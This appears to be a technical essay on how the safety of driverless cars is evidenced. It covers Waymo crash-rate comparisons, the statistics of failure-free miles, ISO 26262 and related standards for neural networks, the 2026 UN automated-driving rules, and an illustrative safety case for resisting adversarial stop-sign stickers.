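The human benchmark is the weakest part of these comparisons. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which would raise Teoh's figure to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

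Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but it has a large effect. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark and 64 per cent below 1.87. The periods and definitions differ, so this is only a rough check. Teoh and colleagues' comparison has the opposite weakness, because they had no mileage by speed limit and so could not adjust for it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in their study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

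Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can be hurt. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang (2026) compared crash severity without using mileage in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and found that empty vehicles explain about 42 per cent of the apparent gap between automated cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is a good argument that occupancy doesn't explain most of the reduction in the injury rate.

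Another problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from their descriptions, and its results matched the contact points in only 7 of the 26. Teoh and colleagues also used descriptions to decide which car had hit the other, although people read them. Jang's estimate from the recorded contact points still shows that automated cars hit the other vehicle in rear-end crashes far less often than human drivers do.

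Comparisons based on insurance claims rely on neither the descriptions nor the police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than for recent cars with driver assistance. Several methods with different weaknesses therefore indicate that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers, though estimates of the difference vary and the results do not apply to other operators.

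### The same car on the same roads

Adding up miles in this way assumes that the car and the roads stay the same and that failures are independent. The researcher in the mailing-list discussion calls these assumptions "invariance of everything" and defends the calculation as a best case. A claim that fails even under these assumptions is too optimistic.

Software updates break the first assumption. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. This fairly measures how safe the service has been, but the next release may behave differently. The hardware changes too. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the system that Waymo introduced for driverless service in February 2026 has about 42 per cent fewer sensors than the previous one. Waymo's fleet passed 200 million miles that month, so the new system can have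 driven at most about 71 million by the end of June. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be 4.2 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Miles driven by an old version are still evidence about a new one if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version met the target and 90 per cent confident that the update made it no worse. The doubts add up to at most 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version meets the target. Each further update adds more doubt unless new evidence removes it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues instead fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver took over. A trend allows for gradual improvement, but it can't predict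 an update that introduces a new fault.

Road conditions also vary, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with no appreciable snowfall. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that all the miles come from urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Failures are not independent if one cause can affect many cars. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods. If deaths came in groups of five, from a flood or a faulty update, a fleet with the human fatality rate would have a fifth as many fatal events as it would if each death occurred separately. It would then take 1.4 billion miles without a death to support the claim that the fleet's fatality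 rate is no higher than the human rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that an assessor doesn't need to assume independence, but doubts about it then have to enter the calculation another way.

### Miles without attackers

Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their calculation has no term for them. If nobody displayed a harmful patch anywhere along 275 million miles, a network that misreads the patch every time would have produced the same record as one that never does, so an assessor could not use the record to choose between them.

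If there were a few attackers, the useful number is how many times cars encountered an attack. Ten encounters without a crash give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the attack's success rate, however many miles the cars drove. Operators usually won't know the number of encounters, because a car that reads an altered sign correctly produces no crash report.

A successful attack can also work repeatedly. In the tests described earlier, the printed signs that fooled production cars did so on nearly every pass. Each test used a single car, but other cars in a fleet with the same network and sensors probably share the weakness. If 200 such cars pass a junction every day and a patch there works half the time, it causes about 100 failures a day. Someone who posts the pattern online can cause failures in several cities at once. For comparison, human drivers travel about 92 million miles per death.

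The operator can suspend the whole service, as Waymo did in Atlanta, or send every car an update, which nobody can do for human drivers. The harm from an attack therefore depends on how quickly the operator recognises it, which the number of accident-free miles doesn't measure.

Crash data are a poor way to find past attacks. Neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang report a deliberate attack on the perception of a vehicle in service, but they did not look for one. If a car braked for a projected stop sign and the car behind ran into it, the crash would count as an ordinary rear-end crash in their categories. The attacks on production cars described earlier were researchers' tests, so they show that some attacks work but not how often anyone tries them on a public road. To find out, operators would have to record the altered signs and suspicious sensor signals their cars encounter, including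 those that cause no crash.

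## How safety certification differs from statistical testing

To establish that a brake controller is safe, carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, rather than counting accident-free miles. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Assessors judge whether the engineers found the hazards and controlled each one rigorously enough. For software, that judgement doesn't depend on a measured failure rate.

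### How ISO 26262 reaches its conclusion

Engineers first list the ways a malfunction could injure someone. They rate each hazard on severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily the driver could prevent the harm). *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous work, and hazards rated below level A need only ordinary quality management.

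Severity and controllability are rated up to 3, and exposure up to 4. The sum of the three ratings determines the level: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Suppose a car fails to recognise a stop sign. The resulting crash could kill someone (severity 3), and cars encounter stop signs on most trips (exposure 4). If an attentive driver can nearly always brake in time, controllability is 1 and the hazard is ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is 3 and the hazard is ASIL D. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) ask whether full autonomy needs an extra rating, C4, since a passenger may be asleep.

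Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as stopping before the line at every stop sign. Engineers split the goal into requirements for the system, then for the software, then for each unit of code, and they write tests for each requirement. An assessor can start from a line of braking code and find the requirement it implements, the hazard behind that requirement and the test that the code passed.

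The ASIL determines how much work goes into each step. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of handling software errors. At ASIL C the standard highly recommends that a failing system give up functions gradually, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent system running in parallel.

Numerical failure targets apply only to random hardware faults, such as a worn contact or a memory cell flipped by radiation. Manufacturers know from experience how often such parts fail, so engineers can add up the rates. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A design fault is present in every copy of the product from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and parts catalogues list no rate for such failures. The standard therefore relies on reviews, coding rules, tests and independent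 assessment to keep design faults out.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Engineers can state the requirement for a brake command in a sentence, but nobody has written a full specification of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, suggest that such a specification may be impossible because people learn categories like this partly from examples. Engineers can still write partial rules. For example, a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall lets the software reject some false detections, but it doesn't help the software find a pedestrian it has missed.

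Road authorities specify a stop sign's shape, colour and lettering, but no document defines the pixels a network receives when the sign is 40 m away, behind a branch, with a sticker on it.

The training images take the place of the missing specification. Koopman and Wagner call them the de facto requirements and ask how anyone could know they are complete. If the images include no stickered signs, a network that misreads such a sign hasn't violated any written requirement more detailed than the safety goal. Good results on the training images prove little, because training adjusts the network to fit them.

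A reviewer also can't trace a requirement, such as recognising octagons, to particular weights among the network's millions. Borg and colleagues conclude that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing don't apply to neural networks. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. A network's code consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, so a tester could execute nearly all of it with one photograph, without ever testing whether the network detects pedestrians.

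Salay and colleagues checked how many of the standard's techniques still work for a trained network. Part 6, which covers software, lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40 per cent of those 34, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no meaning for a trained network. Others carry over unchanged, including tests at boundary values and fault injection, which for a network can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random. However, the highly recommended techniques that carry over are mostly those for the lower ASILs, so they help less with the most serious hazards.

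Updates to a learned network are also harder to trace to requirements. When a programmer corrects one function, engineers can work out which requirements the change affects and repeat those tests. Retraining, however, can change every weight at once, and Salay and colleagues note that even a slightly different training set can alter a network's internal structure arbitrarily. Retraining a network to recognize snow-covered signs might therefore affect how it detects pedestrians at night.

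End-to-end networks are harder to certify because they have no separate units to specify or test. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage their use. Some newer planners are end-to-end, so a manufacturer that uses one has to find another way to argue that it is safe.

Much of the standard still applies. Salay and colleagues point out that a wrong output has the same consequences whatever produced it, so failure analysis needs no change. Engineers can also specify what the training data must contain and check that it does. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviews each requirement in Part 6 and proposes adaptations, though it describes the understanding of safe machine learning as still in its infancy.

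Another approach is to base the safety argument on a monitor instead of the network. Koopman and Wagner describe the monitor as a conventional program that shuts the system down if the network's commands leave a safe range. The network can then make mistakes as long as the monitor works correctly. They report considerable success, for instance in stopping an unmanned vehicle that exceeded its speed limit. After a shutdown, the car needs another system that can stop it safely without a driver, but that system only has to work for a few seconds. A monitor that checks speed needs only a speed measurement, but one that checks whether the car obeys stop signs has to detect the signs.

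### Why testing can't replace the argument

If the chain breaks, direct measurement of the failure rate may not be able to replace it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that very low failure rates can't be measured this way. Aviation's customary target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that target at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

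Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, but Butler and Finelli showed that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. The other way is to run several versions of the program together, each written by a separate team. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. A tester can check each version's failure rate in about 300,000 hours, but checking that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as the original problem.

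It is even harder to argue that two neural networks will fail independently, because they may share training images and an adversarial patch that fools one can also fool the other. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian detectors with different designs and training sets, so that a disagreement between them indicates a likely error.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One version of their argument is Bayesian. Suppose that an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the software then runs for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours without one is

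t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To be 99 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours, an assessor needs 99,000 failure-free hours. An assessor with good reasons to expect reliable software would need fewer, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the test. Littlewood says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

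At an average of 25 mph, the 2013 fatality rate for human driving comes to about one death in 3.7 million hours, or 270 times the aviation target. Mileage calculations therefore give hundreds of millions of miles instead of tens of billions. Methods such as importance sampling can estimate much lower probabilities, but only for failures that the simulator reproduces.

Nobody can verify that the reviews and coding rules required for certification achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours if that rate can't be measured. Rigorous development is a good reason to expect fewer design faults, but ASIL D doesn't correspond to any demonstrated failure rate for software.

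### What the later standards add, and whether they cover a sticker

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A network that misreads a stickered sign may be working as trained, with no broken part or programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or a dirty lens, that make a fault-free system behave dangerously. They test the known conditions, then use random tests, simulation and road driving to estimate the remaining risk from unknown conditions. Of these standards, ISO 21448 gives statistical sampling the clearest role.

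ISO 21448 covers a sticker on a road sign only if it wasn't meant to fool the car, though the network may make the same error either way. An advertisement stuck there without thought of cars is a triggering condition, but a pattern designed to fool the car is a cybersecurity threat, which the standard excludes from its scope.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both safety standards to AI in vehicles. It covers the choice and checking of training data, the design of the network, and monitoring after release. Under the standard, misreading the sign counts as an insufficiency in the network's output. Manufacturers provide evidence of safety through a reasoned argument that combines data checks, test results and safeguards elsewhere in the car. The standard doesn't set a perturbation budget or a maximum error rate, so a manufacturer could follow it and still test only against weak attacks.

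UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly by Koopman, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the manufacturer. If a car relies on reading road signs, a safety case that ignored altered signs would be incomplete. An assessor could accept attack tests, certificates or sampling estimates as evidence, provided that each supports the claim it is used for.

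ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems and their interfaces. Engineers can apply it to an adversarial sticker on a stop sign by treating the camera as an interface. They describe each threat, rate the possible harm, and rate how feasible the attack is from the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The sticker rates as easy on access and equipment because stop signs are unguarded and printers are cheap, and it takes less expertise once someone publishes a working pattern. The result is a risk category, which doesn't measure how often the attack works.

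The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a legal condition for selling a vehicle. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which a metal road sign does not have. Its list of threats does not mention road signs. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

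On a broad reading, a sticker on a sign manipulates what a camera collects in the same way. However, the entry appears under physical manipulation of vehicle systems, and its countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which a carmaker can't do for a sign at a public junction. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority has grounds to ask about stickers, although a manufacturer can still argue that they fall outside the definition.

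The evidence under Regulation 155 is mainly documentary. The authority checks the manufacturer's risk assessment, test results and countermeasures, then tests a vehicle to verify that it has the countermeasures. "Sampling" in UNECE's text means spot checks focused on high risks, with no random draws and no confidence level. The manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing", which could mean three drives past one printed sign or 300 past new ones. It must also report on attacks at least once a year and notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity. The authority then decides whether a new assessment is necessary.

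### The law at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, undergo an audit of their safety management, and monitor their cars in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), testing combines simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must document a safety case.

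The rules set no single numerical pass mark, so an approval authority has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is good enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the January draft, stresses the draft's reliance on the safety case. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still under discussion in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The same requirements exist in two legal forms because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a member that applies a regulation recognises approvals that other members grant under it. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

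For the 1958 agreement, the new rules are draft UN Regulation 185, which will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 members object. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so, and it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

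The version under the 1998 agreement is already a global technical regulation, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each country has to start its own process to adopt it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, explains that a country may decide against adopting it and give its reasons in writing.

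**European Union.** An authority has to approve each vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Regulation 2018/858 brings UN regulations into this system (European Commission, 2025). One of these, UN Regulation 155, has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A separate EU regulation, 2022/1426, opened type approval to fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first only in small series.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But Article 2 exempts AI covered by vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15, so a car that misreads a sign with stickers on it doesn't currently breach that article. The Commission must instead take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components under vehicle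 law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government does not approve them before sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. No federal safety standard tests whether an automated driving system obeys a stop sign. In *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), NHTSA asked how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving. In January 2026 it also asked for comments on the draft UN rules. The United States voted for those rules in June, but the vote didn't change domestic law. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

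The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for authorising self-driving vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The UK also belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 would offer manufacturers a second set of requirements to meet.

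Manufacturers need government approval before they sell a vehicle in China. China helped write the global technical regulation for automated driving systems with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Its representative told a UN working group in January that the corresponding national regulation would follow the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer whose safety case is acceptable elsewhere may therefore face further requirements in China.

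### The two approaches side by side

| | Certification | Statistical testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of claim | A vehicle type or system, for a stated use | The failure probability of one version on one operating distribution |
| Source of confidence | Hazard analysis, traceable requirements, rigorous work and review | The number of independent runs and how many failed |
| Treatment of attackers | Mostly separate, under cybersecurity rules written for vehicle components | Absent, unless the tester includes a named attack in each run |
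| Effect of an update | Engineers assess what changed, and the authority may require new checks | The old estimate doesn't cover the new version without a further argument |
| Who judges | An authority, an independent assessor or, in the United States, the manufacturer | Anyone who can check the data, the distribution and the calculation |

The approaches overlap in practice, since ISO 21448 and the UN safety case both allow statistical results. A hazard analysis can list a hazard that the simulator omits, which a million simulated runs can't reveal. But it can't determine whether the detector misses one sign in a thousand or one in a million, which testing can at least partly settle.

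Neither the safety standards nor the cybersecurity rules clearly cover a sticker placed on a road sign to fool a self-driving car. The safety standards leave attacks to the cybersecurity rules, which mostly concern messages, software and hardware in the car. A manufacturer could therefore complete the documents for both without testing the car on an altered sign.

### A safety case for the stop sign

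Suppose a manufacturer wants approval to operate a driverless car on specified roads in daylight and dry weather. The top claim is that the risk of the car running a stop sign under these conditions is acceptably low. The claims below support it, using illustrative numbers.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When the planner requests a stop, the brakes stop the car. | Reviews, tests and hardware failure rates under ISO 26262, at ASIL D | Yes, by established methods |
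| 2. With no attacker, the car runs the sign in fewer than one approach in a million. | Three million random simulated approaches and 3,000 real ones, all without a failure | In the simulator; real approaches alone support one in 1,000 |
| 3. No change of up to 1/255 per colour value hides the sign in the recorded approaches. | Exact certificates for all 45 frames of each recorded approach between 45 m and 15 m | Yes, for those frames, if a verifier can handle the detector |
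| 4. Patches that a named white-box method computes, covering up to a fifth of the sign's face, succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of approaches. | Three hundred random track approaches, each with a new patch, all without a failure | Yes, for that method and those conditions |
| 5. The operator will notice if the car starts missing signs in service. | Road data, including logged misses at known signs, and drills with altered signs | Partly |
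| 6. **No patch covering up to a fifth of the sign's face, by any method, can make the car run the sign.** | **None** | **No** |

Claim 2 depends heavily on how well the simulator matches the road, because the real approaches alone do not rule out a failure rate 1,000 times the claimed one. Claim 3 does not support claim 6, because a patch can change a pixel by any amount and so exceeds the certified limit.

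Claim 4 is the closest to claim 6 in subject, but repeated runs with one method, however many, can't cover methods that nobody has tried. Patch certificates could in principle support claim 6, but they would have to cover a detector that finds signs at a distance, in every frame that matters. Published certificates work mainly for classifiers.

The statistical claims are also uncertain. If the assessor accepts claims 2 and 4 at 95 per cent confidence each, the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90 per cent. Road miles without attackers can't support claims 4 or 6, but they can support claim 5 if the operator recorded how the detector performed at signs whose positions were already known.

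Retraining the detector doesn't affect claim 1, because the brakes haven't changed. But the manufacturer has to recompute the certificates and either repeat the simulations and track tests or justify reusing the old results. It should also compute new patches for the new weights, because patches that failed against the old detector are a poor test of the new one.

The assessor can reject the safety case because of claim 6, or accept the gap as a known risk and require close monitoring. The manufacturer can also change the car so that the case no longer needs the claim. For example, a map could list every permanent stop sign, and conventional software could make the car stop at each one regardless of what the camera reports. Hiding one of those signs from the camera would then not prevent the car from stopping. Engineers can specify, review and trace that software under ISO 26262.

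The new design depends on other claims. The map has to be current, and the car still needs the camera to detect signs the map doesn't yet include, such as one put up yesterday or a temporary one at roadworks. The car also has to know its position, which the lidar attacks described earlier can disturb. An appearing attack also remains possible, because a car that obeys temporary signs can't ignore every sign missing from its map.
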